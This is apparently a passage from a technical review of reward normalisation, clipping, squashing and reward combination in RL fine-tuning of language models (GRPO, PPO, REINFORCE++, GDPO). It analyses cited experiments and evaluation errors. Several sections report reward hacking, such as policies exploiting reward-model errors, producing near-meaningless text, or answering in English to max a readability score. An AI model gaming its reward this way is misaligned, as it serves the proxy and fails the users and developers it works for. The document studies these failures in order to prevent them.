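The bias follows from the formula for a checkable reward of 0 or 1. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% or 90%, and 0.1 at 1% or 99%. Dividing multiplies the gradient by 2, 3.3 and 10 respectively. In very large groups without a KL penalty, the expected update for a prompt becomes

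$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big),$$

so training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate from 90% to 100% then counts 3.2 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Small groups limit the bias. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, point out that a group of eight with mixed results has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The standard deviation of its rewards therefore lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such prompts by a factor of at most 1.5.

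A reward model's scores have no such lower limit, and their spread has no fixed link to difficulty. A small spread may mean that the responses are about equally good or that the reward model cannot tell them apart.

### Small spreads and noise

When all the responses to a prompt score about the same, the divisor approaches zero. The advantages stay bounded because the numerator shrinks too, although Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *REINFORCE++* that they "explode". The average squared advantage in a group is always 1, and no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. However, the division gives meaningless differences as much weight as meaningful ones. If the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the whole spread of prompt A's scores could be error, and A would still get the same weight as B.

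Experiments on language-model agents support the idea that models learn less from prompts whose rewards vary little. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained mostly 3-billion-parameter models on puzzles, navigation and mathematics, using rewards from the environment rather than a learned reward model. They sorted prompts into six buckets by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. Prompts with almost no variance still produced substantial task gradients, but they describe those gradients as carrying almost no useful signal.

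They then trained four models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each using a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by variance, at every step. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter reached a success rate of 21.1%. The others reached 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from higher to lower variance.

This evidence is about prompts, not the division, because Wang and colleagues use undivided advantages in their analysis. When they compare algorithms, GRPO has a higher average peak success rate than Dr. GRPO, 67.5% against 55.8%. Almost all of that difference comes from FrozenLake, a navigation game where GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. On the other three tasks, they were within a percentage point of each other. Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division either.

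A large spread in rewards isn't always informative. As Wang and colleagues made the moves in FrozenLake more random, selecting high-variance prompts helped less, and it stopped helping at 80% randomness. An unreliable reward model could likewise produce large but meaningless gaps between rewards.

Amplified noise should be a bigger problem with learned rewards than with checkable ones, whose spread in a group of eight is either zero or fairly large. Reward model scores for eight nearly identical responses may differ only slightly, but dividing by that small spread would still produce full-size advantages. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, usually only to prevent division by zero, but a larger constant could limit this effect. With a constant of 0.5, prompt A's advantages would be ±0.17 and prompt B's ±0.80.

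### When the same response can earn different rewards

The clearest evidence that dividing by the spread does harm comes from forecasting. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search dated news articles and give probabilities for events. The main reward was the negative Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score best by saying 70%.

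All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome, and the spread of their scores depends on that outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the incentive to be truthful. Dividing by the standard deviation, in very large groups, replaces the true probability $q_k$ of outcome $k$ with a target proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{s_k+\epsilon},$$

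where $s_k$ is the spread of scores when outcome $k$ occurs and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the divisor.

For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the policy's forecasts cluster tightly around 70%. Small differences between forecasts change the Brier score 7/3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it happens. Dividing by the spread cancels this difference, which gives extra weight to the more likely outcome. The forecast with the best expected score is then 84% instead of 70%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the same calculation gives a target of 93%, and the target keeps moving towards certainty as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible.

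Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, with and without dividing rewards by the spread within each prompt. They did this once with the Brier score as the reward and once with a logarithmic score, and tested the model on 797 forecasts about 230 events. With either reward, the division made both scores progressively worse over training. The accuracy of the model's top choice hardly changed. The scores worsened mainly because the model's probabilities became too extreme, which hurt its calibration.

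This failure shouldn't occur in ordinary RLHF. A fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, and raising one response's score while the others in its group stay the same never lowers its normalised advantage. The failure could still occur if the whole group shared some random part of the reward, for instance if developers picked one human rater at random to judge each group.

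### Division as a choice of step size

Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the spread gives each prompt a suitable step size. A large step can overshoot where an objective curves sharply, so a standard rule makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature. For checkable rewards, they prove that near the current policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Larger steps are therefore safe for prompts with a small spread, and dividing by the spread makes their steps larger.

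Their theorem bounds how quickly the gradient shrinks, which measures progress towards a point where training stops. Compared with the bound for undivided updates, the bound with the division contains an extra factor

$$C = \tfrac{5}{2} \times (\text{average standard deviation over prompts and steps}).$$

Dividing gives the better bound when $C$ is below 1, which means the average standard deviation is below 0.4. This condition would fail if every success rate stayed between 20% and 80%. In the paper's training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, $C$ ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones.

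The proof assumes a simplified policy with fixed features, one correct answer per question, no KL penalty, and gradients for different prompts that don't interfere. The last assumption was roughly true at the start of training and less so later. The proof also compares two upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily mean faster training. Most importantly, the theory uses exact gradients and exact standard deviations, so it leaves out the noise that division could amplify, which is the main point on which the two sides differ.

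All the experiments used mathematics problems, groups of eight and the same group-mean baseline. The table gives final accuracies with standard deviations across three seeds. The 7-billion-parameter results are averages over the last three evaluations on the training problems.

| Divisor | 1.5B, GSM8K easier | 1.5B, GSM8K harder | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
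| Batch-wide standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, dividing rewards by the spread within each prompt scored higher than not dividing on all three tests, even though Ge and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best without division. The two methods performed equally well for the first 100 of 500 iterations and separated once success rates began to differ between prompts. $C$ was already below 1 before then, so a small $C$ is not enough to produce a visible benefit.

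Ge and colleagues' claim that the three schemes are statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion parameters applies only to the run in the table. That model could solve 68% of its training problems at the start, so few prompts had mixed results. In a second 7-billion-parameter run, they trained on harder problems and tested on separate competition problems. Per-prompt division finished about 2 points ahead of batch-wide division and 6 points ahead of no division. That run used only one seed, so the lead could be partly due to chance.

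A proposed variant, IS-GRPO, samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides the rewards by that standard deviation. The two operations cancel on average, so the expected update points in the same direction as it would without the division. This keeps the adjusted step sizes without favouring very easy or very hard questions. IS-GRPO scored 87.1 in the three-seed run, a point above the undivided version.

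Part of the step-size argument extends to learned rewards. For any reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ on a prompt, the curvature of the expected reward is

$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mu)\,M\big], \qquad M = \nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^{\top} + \nabla^2\log\pi,$$

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size to $s$ times a quantity that depends only on the policy. Low-spread prompts are therefore flat at the current policy whatever the source of the reward. But if the small differences between scores are mostly reward model error, a larger step only takes the policy further in a random direction. Ge and colleagues leave RLHF to future work.

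### Dividing by the spread of the batch

REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch, as PPO implementations typically do, but without a value network. Its basic form needs only one response per prompt and subtracts the KL penalty from the score before normalising. A second version samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the mean of each prompt's group, and then normalises over the batch. The batch mean is already zero by that point, so normalising only divides by the batch standard deviation.

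Within one batch, this second version weights prompts exactly as Dr. GRPO's undivided advantages do. It differs in the overall size of the updates, which batch-wide division keeps steady when developers change the reward model's scale or when rewards become more alike during training. Ge and colleagues note that the optimiser does not fully cancel a factor that changes from batch to batch.

Hu and colleagues argue for the larger batch on the grounds that GRPO's advantages are biased. Their proof compares the normalised advantage with the raw difference between a reward and its expected value, and by that standard dividing by almost any constant would count as bias. The more important part is that a response's own score affects its divisor. For normally distributed rewards in a group of $N$, they show that the average squared divisor for a response $z$ standard deviations from the prompt's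 expected reward is

$$s^2\,\frac{(N-1)^2+(N-1)z^2}{N^2}.$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a response with an unusual reward increases its own divisor and shrinks its own advantage. If rewards for a prompt have standard deviation $s$, the square root of the expected variance in a group of four is $0.75s$ when one response has an average score and $1.15s$ when it scores two standard deviations above average. In a batch of 1,024, one score has almost no effect on the divisor. With a learned reward model, dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the advantages of both excellent responses and overrated ones.

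On checkable rewards, Hu and colleagues found batch-wide division better in most of their tests. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python tools, batch-wide division with a group-mean baseline averaged 24.1% on five competition benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. That method also estimated the KL penalty differently from GRPO, which could account for some of the gain. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, with the largest benefit on puzzles harder than those in training. They don't report how much results varied across seeds. Ge and colleagues found the opposite on similar rewards, with per-prompt division doing better than batch-wide division.

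Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment with a reward model learned from about 700,000 human preference pairs. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts. The scores below are from Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Divisor | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch-wide | 46.7 | 832 |
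| GRPO | 4 | Each group's | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | None | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | None | 45.1 | 805 |

The tie between REINFORCE++ and GRPO gives little evidence about the effect of the divisor, because the two methods also differ in group size, in their baselines and in where they apply the KL penalty. GRPO and RLOO are easier to compare because both use groups of four and their baselines differ only by a constant factor. GRPO's 2.2-point lead over RLOO is therefore weak evidence for dividing within each prompt. But these two methods can also differ in how they apply the KL penalty, and without repeated runs the lead may be due to chance.

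During training, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ stayed much closer to the reference model. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting errors in the reward model. Dividing by the spread could explain this more simply, because it weakens GRPO's KL penalty relative to the reward on any prompt with a spread below 1. It doesn't weaken the penalty in REINFORCE++, which is part of the reward and is scaled with it. So even with the same KL coefficient, the two methods would not have kept their policies equally close to the reference model.

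## What changes when rewards are clipped, squashed or added together?

Clipping and squashing shrink some gaps between scores more than others, unlike adding a constant to every score or dividing every score by the same number. This uneven shrinking changes which policy is best, and no choice of KL coefficient can reverse the change. When several rewards are added together, the one with the largest spread can determine almost every update, even if developers meant all of them to count equally.

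### Why the shape of the reward matters

Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If a developer replaces $r$ with some increasing function $f(r)$, the odds of response $y_1$ against $y_2$ change by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{f(r_1)-f(r_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The next table uses the earlier example of three responses with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and scores of 0, 1 and 2. The KL coefficient is 1 throughout.

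| Reward used | A | B | C | Factor for B over A | Factor for C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 28% | 38% | 34% | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Half the score | 44% | 36% | 20% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Score clipped at 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(r)$ | 49% | 36% | 15% | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Sigmoid, $\sigma(r)$ | 53% | 34% | 13% | 1.26 | 1.16 |

The original scores are evenly spaced, so the two factors are equal for every value of $\beta$. The factors differ in the last three rows, so no change to $\beta$ could produce those policies from the original scores. Clipping removes C's reward advantage over B, so the two keep their reference odds of 3 to 1.

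Transforming one response's score can also change the updates for responses whose scores stay the same. In the earlier group with scores of 1, 2, 2.5 and 4.5, clipping at 2.5 changes only the last score. But the group mean falls from 2.5 to 2, so the third response's advantage rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Clipping in PPO

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested clipping on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With plain PPO, the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. The responses also grew longer, and the distribution of their scores developed a long tail.

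The researchers first tried reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running standard deviation. Training followed much the same course with and without it. This fits the algebra, because a common divisor leaves an extreme score as attractive as before relative to the others. They then normalised the rewards and clipped the result:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big).$$

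Training was more stable with clipping than with plain PPO. Runs with different clipping limits were similar at first, but looser limits later let the policy change more and collect more reward. Reward no longer matched human judgement by then, so the extra reward was not evidence of better responses. Even with a tight limit of 0.3, the training metrics kept drifting upwards, which the researchers took as a sign that a longer run would collapse too.

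If scores are normally distributed, a limit of 0.3 clips 76% of them to either 0.3 or −0.3, so the reward mostly just separates above-average responses from below-average ones. The paper recommends a looser limit combined with other constraints, and found the KL penalty critical for longer training.

Clipping the advantages had a similar stabilising effect, but the right limit was harder to find, so the paper advises developers to constrain the reward instead. Theory also supports this, because clipping the reward defines a new reward, and subtracting a baseline from it still adds no bias. When the advantage is clipped, the baseline has already been subtracted, so it affects which responses lose part of their advantage, and its average effect is no longer zero.

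### Squashing around a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a sigmoid-type curve from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, and they want the policy to multiply each response's reference probability by

$$P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

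The standard objective leads to this policy if the training reward $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The transformed reward rises almost one for one with the original score when that score is far below the reference score, and barely rises when it is far above. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. The smaller factor seems safer because a reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such responses.

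The reference score has to be specific to the prompt, because the arbitrary zero point of the scores matters once the reward goes through a nonlinear transformation. Without a reference score, the log-sigmoid shrinks the gap between scores of 1 and 0 to 0.38, but the gap between 6 and 5 to 0.004. The policy would learn almost nothing from a prompt whose responses scored 6 and 5.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. Because they trained with many KL coefficients, they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win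 rates at every distance, whether measured with a prompted language model or a larger reward model. It also made policies less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

In a separate test on helpfulness, Wang and colleagues applied each half of the transformation alone. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as expected, because it shifts every reward for a given prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference score did worse than using the raw reward.

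### Bounded rewards and reward hacking

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm, so the reward lies between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\big).$$

The $M$ reference scores come from the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to one of those reference responses. The default was ten references, but one worked about as well.

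Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval and average scores on MT-Bench, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. $\mu$ and $s$ are a running mean and standard deviation.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
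| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to $\mu \pm s$ | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid with references | 70.8% | 5.06 |

In one of the severe failures, a policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and replied with a nearly meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms.

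Clipping may have failed because its limits moved. As the policy's responses scored higher, the running mean rose, which raised the upper limit. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues capped scores at fixed values and found that lower caps reduced reward hacking.

The fifth row is harder to explain by the shape of the reward, because dividing by the range is an affine change at any given moment. But it also shrinks the rewards. If the range is eight standard deviations, the normalised rewards have a standard deviation of 0.125 instead of 1, which makes the KL penalty eight times as strong relative to the reward. The sigmoid also strengthens the penalty, since its slope is never more than a quarter. Fu and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at 0.005 in this comparison, and elsewhere they found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores. Part of the sigmoid's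 lead over raw scores may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing results at equal distances from the starting model.

The shape could still matter over longer training. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell for the range-based method but held up for the sigmoid. The reward model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 80%, and the sigmoid adds little reward beyond that point. But Fu and colleagues say the method does little to improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly keeps later checkpoints from getting worse.

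The benefit also depended on the model and the algorithm. In PPO runs on a dialogue dataset, raw scores led to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but not on Qwen3-4B. With GRPO, the sigmoid ended with a higher win rate than raw scores on Llama (about 62% against 52%) and a slightly lower one on Qwen (81% against 84%). Fu and colleagues suggest that the method mostly helps by stabilising the value network, which GRPO doesn't have. The sigmoid may also help less with GRPO because dividing by the group's standard deviation partly undoes the squashing. If two responses score 3 points above the reference and two score 4 points above it, the sigmoid shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.03, but after the division the advantages are ±1 with or without the sigmoid.

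Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 pairs of responses from the PPO runs with the sigmoid. One preferred the policy's response 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%. The rate was similar, 68.5%, with GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge in the dialogue experiments. This agreement supports using that judge, but people did not compare the sigmoid with raw scores.

### How one reward dominates a sum

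Many systems add a learned score to other rewards, such as checks on format or length. (Llama 2 avoids this by using either its safety score or its helpfulness score for each response.) With equal weights, each reward's influence depends on its spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in very large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and GRPO's advantage is

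$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the spread of that reward and $\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}$ is the spread of the sum. For two unrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward accounts for 96% of the variance in the advantages.

Once rewards have been added together, dividing the sum by its standard deviation cannot restore the balance between them. The next table shows a group of four responses, each with a pass-or-fail check and a learned score.

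| Response | Check | Learned score | Sum | Advantage: add, then normalise | Advantage: normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | −0.18 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.23 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.23 | −1.00 |
| Fourth | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.61 | 0.57 |

If the code adds the rewards before normalising them, the only response that becomes more likely is one that fails the check. If it normalises the rewards separately before adding them, the second response, which passes the check and has a middling score, gets the largest advantage.

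Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using automatic measures of accuracy and readability as the two rewards. Readability varied more, and when the two rewards were added together, GRPO eventually produced a model that answered in simple English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this model had a win rate of 35.6% against the untrained model, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with each reward normalised separately.

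### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (2026) describes a similar method from Nvidia, which normalises each reward within its group, adds the results with any chosen weights, and normalises the sum over the batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, mainly object that GRPO loses information. If two responses each receive two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Before the batch step, GDPO makes the second pair's advantages twice as large as the first's.

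All their experiments used checkable rewards. In one, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Average tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without standard-deviation division | 29.26% | 0% |
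| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The 0% is striking because accuracy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training, but the different ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. When all four responses to a prompt are equally correct, only the format reward separates them. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, that difference stays small compared with the differences on prompts where the correctness reward varies by up to 6 points. The result is therefore relevant to the dispute over dividing by standard deviations, but only when rewards with different ranges are added together.

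Normalising each reward separately gives the rewards equal spreads, but it doesn't make them equally important or prevent double counting. According to Ichihara and colleagues' formula for their method, if two of three rewards are identical and the third is unrelated, the duplicated reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the total advantage and the third has a correlation of 0.45. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a normalisation based on correlations, but adding it to GDPO multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so this imbalance would remain.

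Changing the weights of the rewards may not be enough to set priorities. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model quickly learned to keep its answers short, putting brevity ahead of correctness. Halving the weight of the length reward had little effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers did help. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

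*What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. Four attempts with variants of GDPO failed to beat a single combined reward with this condition. The guide attributes this to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. However, one of these runs was unstable or crashed, and another ran out of memory at around step 213.

### A learned score among bounded checks

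The clearest test of adding a learned human-preference score to checkable rewards comes from architecture. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, trained small models to draw floor plans. Their reward model learned from 90,000 pairwise preferences of architects, and its scores had no upper limit. Checks of geometry and function gave rewards between 0 and 1. Before adding the rewards, the researchers squashed the learned score with

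$$\hat R = \tanh(R/\alpha),$$

which keeps it between −1 and 1. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with GRPO at several values of $\alpha$, using three seeds for each.

| Setting | Learned reward at the end | Geometry | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squashing | 28.7 | 0.383 | 0.761 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.994 | 0.853 | 0.951 |
| $\alpha=3$ | 0.988 | 0.851 | 0.948 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 0.954 | 0.771 | 0.922 |

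Without squashing, the learned reward grew far larger than any reward from the checks, and geometry results suffered most. The unsquashed runs also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.192 for geometry. Results were almost the same for any $\alpha$ from 1 to 4.

With squashing, the learned reward ended close to its ceiling. At $\alpha=3$, its final value of 0.988 corresponds to a raw score of about 7.7, where one more point adds only 0.006, so almost all the remaining incentive came from the checks. At $\alpha=10$, the final value corresponds to a raw score of about 19. The curve flattens later at this setting, which may be why results on the checks were worse.

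Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues did not try dividing the learned score by a constant without squashing it, so the ablation can't separate the effect of a smaller scale from the effect of squashing. They also didn't subtract a reference score for each prompt, which Wang and colleagues had found essential for the log-sigmoid. Floor-plan prompts are much more alike than requests to a chatbot, so their zero points may differ less.

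## What do preference evaluations show about these choices?

A rise in the reward model's score doesn't show that anyone would prefer the new responses. In four experiments, a judge compared responses after a change to a normalisation step or a baseline, and the reported differences were as large as 32 percentage points. In each experiment, something else that affects win rates also changed.

| Source | What changed | Policies | Judge | Checkpoint judged | Repeated training runs |
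|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reward whitening on or off | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | Last | Four seeds without whitening, unstated with it |
| *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* | Subtracting a reference mean before PPO | Llama 7B | GPT-4, then people | Highest reward | None reported |
| Wu and colleagues | P3O instead of PPO | Pythia, 1B and 6B | GPT-4 | Highest reward | None reported |
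| *Back to Basics* | RLOO and simpler methods instead of PPO | Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B | GPT-4 | Highest reward | None reported |

### Response length

Huang and colleagues tested whitening on Reddit summaries. GPT-3.5 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, shown in random order, for accuracy, coverage and coherence. Without whitening, their best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons. Whitening lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter. The paper plots both effects but doesn't give numbers for their size.

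The researchers then grouped summaries by their length relative to the human-written summary of the same post. Within these groups, models trained with and without whitening performed similarly. The main plot of this comparison covers one seed of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Two models can perform equally well at every length and still have different overall win rates. Suppose both win 50% of comparisons with their short summaries and 70% with their long ones. A model that writes long summaries 80% of the time then wins 66% overall, while one that writes them 40% of the time wins 58%.

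Whitening therefore probably lowered the win rate by shortening the summaries, as a negative per-token constant would. It is less clear whether the shorter summaries were worse for readers. Win rates rose with length, which Huang and colleagues say could mean either that GPT-3.5 is biased towards long summaries or that longer summaries are better. With a limit of 53 tokens, an extra clause may well add something important. Grouping by length may also compare the models on different kinds of posts, since a model that rarely writes long summaries may write them only for unusual posts.

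Length could explain even more of the results in *Back to Basics*. The paper compares several methods on Reddit summaries and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared responses to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's summaries or preferred responses. In the table, vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's value network but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops the limit on probability ratios. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a moving average of past rewards.

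| Method | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, HH with Pythia | Win rate, HH with Llama | Average tokens, HH with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |

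In the Llama runs, ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by response length. RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled responses, nearly fits this pattern. Its win rate was 58.4% with an average of 52.8 tokens when it chose from two samples, and 63.3% with 62.4 tokens when it chose from four. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) averaged 104 tokens but won only 61.9%, so extra length seems to stop helping at around 60 tokens.

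This pattern may reflect a preference for longer responses, but a better policy may also learn to give fuller answers. The paper has no comparison at equal length to separate these explanations. PPO's responses average 16.5 tokens, barely a sentence, so PPO may have been badly tuned, regardless of how good its baseline is.

Wu and colleagues compared PPO with P3O, which compares two responses to the same prompt, on HH. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses 57.0% of the time, even though they averaged 80 tokens and PPO's averaged 109. It also preferred them to the starting model's responses, which averaged 113 tokens, 69.3% of the time. Any bias GPT-4 had towards longer responses would have lowered both percentages.

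### How much of the "human" margin came from people?

Of the four sets of experiments, only the contrastive-reward ones include human judgements. The method samples five responses from the starting model, subtracts their average score from the reward, then runs PPO. The paper reports margins over ordinary PPO, calculated as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The "human" margins are 17.7 points for harmlessness, 23.0 for helpfulness, 28.0 for Reddit summaries and 6.1 for a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU).

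These figures combine verdicts from people and GPT-4. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If it chose the same response both times, its verdict stood. Three people voted only on pairs that GPT-4 called a tie or judged inconsistently. Subtracting the wins and losses decided by GPT-4 from the combined totals shows how people voted on the pairs they saw.

| Task | GPT-4 undecided | People chose the new method | People chose PPO | Margin from GPT-4 alone | Combined margin |
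|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 67.6% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| Helpfulness | 68.6% | 27.4% | 18.7% | 9.8 | 18.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| PKU safety | 58.3% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 7.1 | 6.1 |

(All percentages are shares of the full set of pairs. The remaining undecided pairs were ties for people too.)

Human evaluators preferred the new method on harmlessness and helpfulness but were almost evenly split on the other two tasks. The largest reported margin was 28 points, on summaries, and 27 of those points came from GPT-4's judgments.

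The helpfulness row uses a margin of 18.5 because the published 23.0 is probably a copying error. The paper's main table reports 58.0% wins, 7.0% ties and 35.0% losses against PPO on helpfulness, exactly the same as its results against DPO on summaries. The other HH results all fit a sample of 102 prompts to within rounding, although the paper gives the number as 100. The duplicated figures fit 100 prompts, as the summary results do, but not 102. A separate table, on the effect of using more reference responses, reports 48.0%, 22.5% and 29.5% for the helpfulness comparison with PPO. These figures fit 102 prompts and give the margin of 18.5.

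The summary results contain another error. Wins of 59%, ties of 13% and losses of 31% add up to 103%. If only one of these numbers is wrong, the true margin of wins over losses is 25, 28 or 31 points. Both errors remain in the latest revision of *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, dated 14 March 2024. The percentages in a GPT-4 comparison with the starting model also add up to more than 100% (103.9%).

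The summary results in the table on reference responses are inconsistent. The table's heading gives the order as wins, losses and ties, but the printed margins make sense only if the middle number is ties and the last is losses. In that order, the method won 42% and lost 45% with one reference response, and won 34% and lost 49% with three, yet the table lists these as gains of 3 and 15 points. Either someone swapped the wins and losses in those two rows, or the method lost to PPO until it had five references. A swap seems more likely, because the paper's text treats both results as improvements and an automatic judge also favoured the method in both cases.

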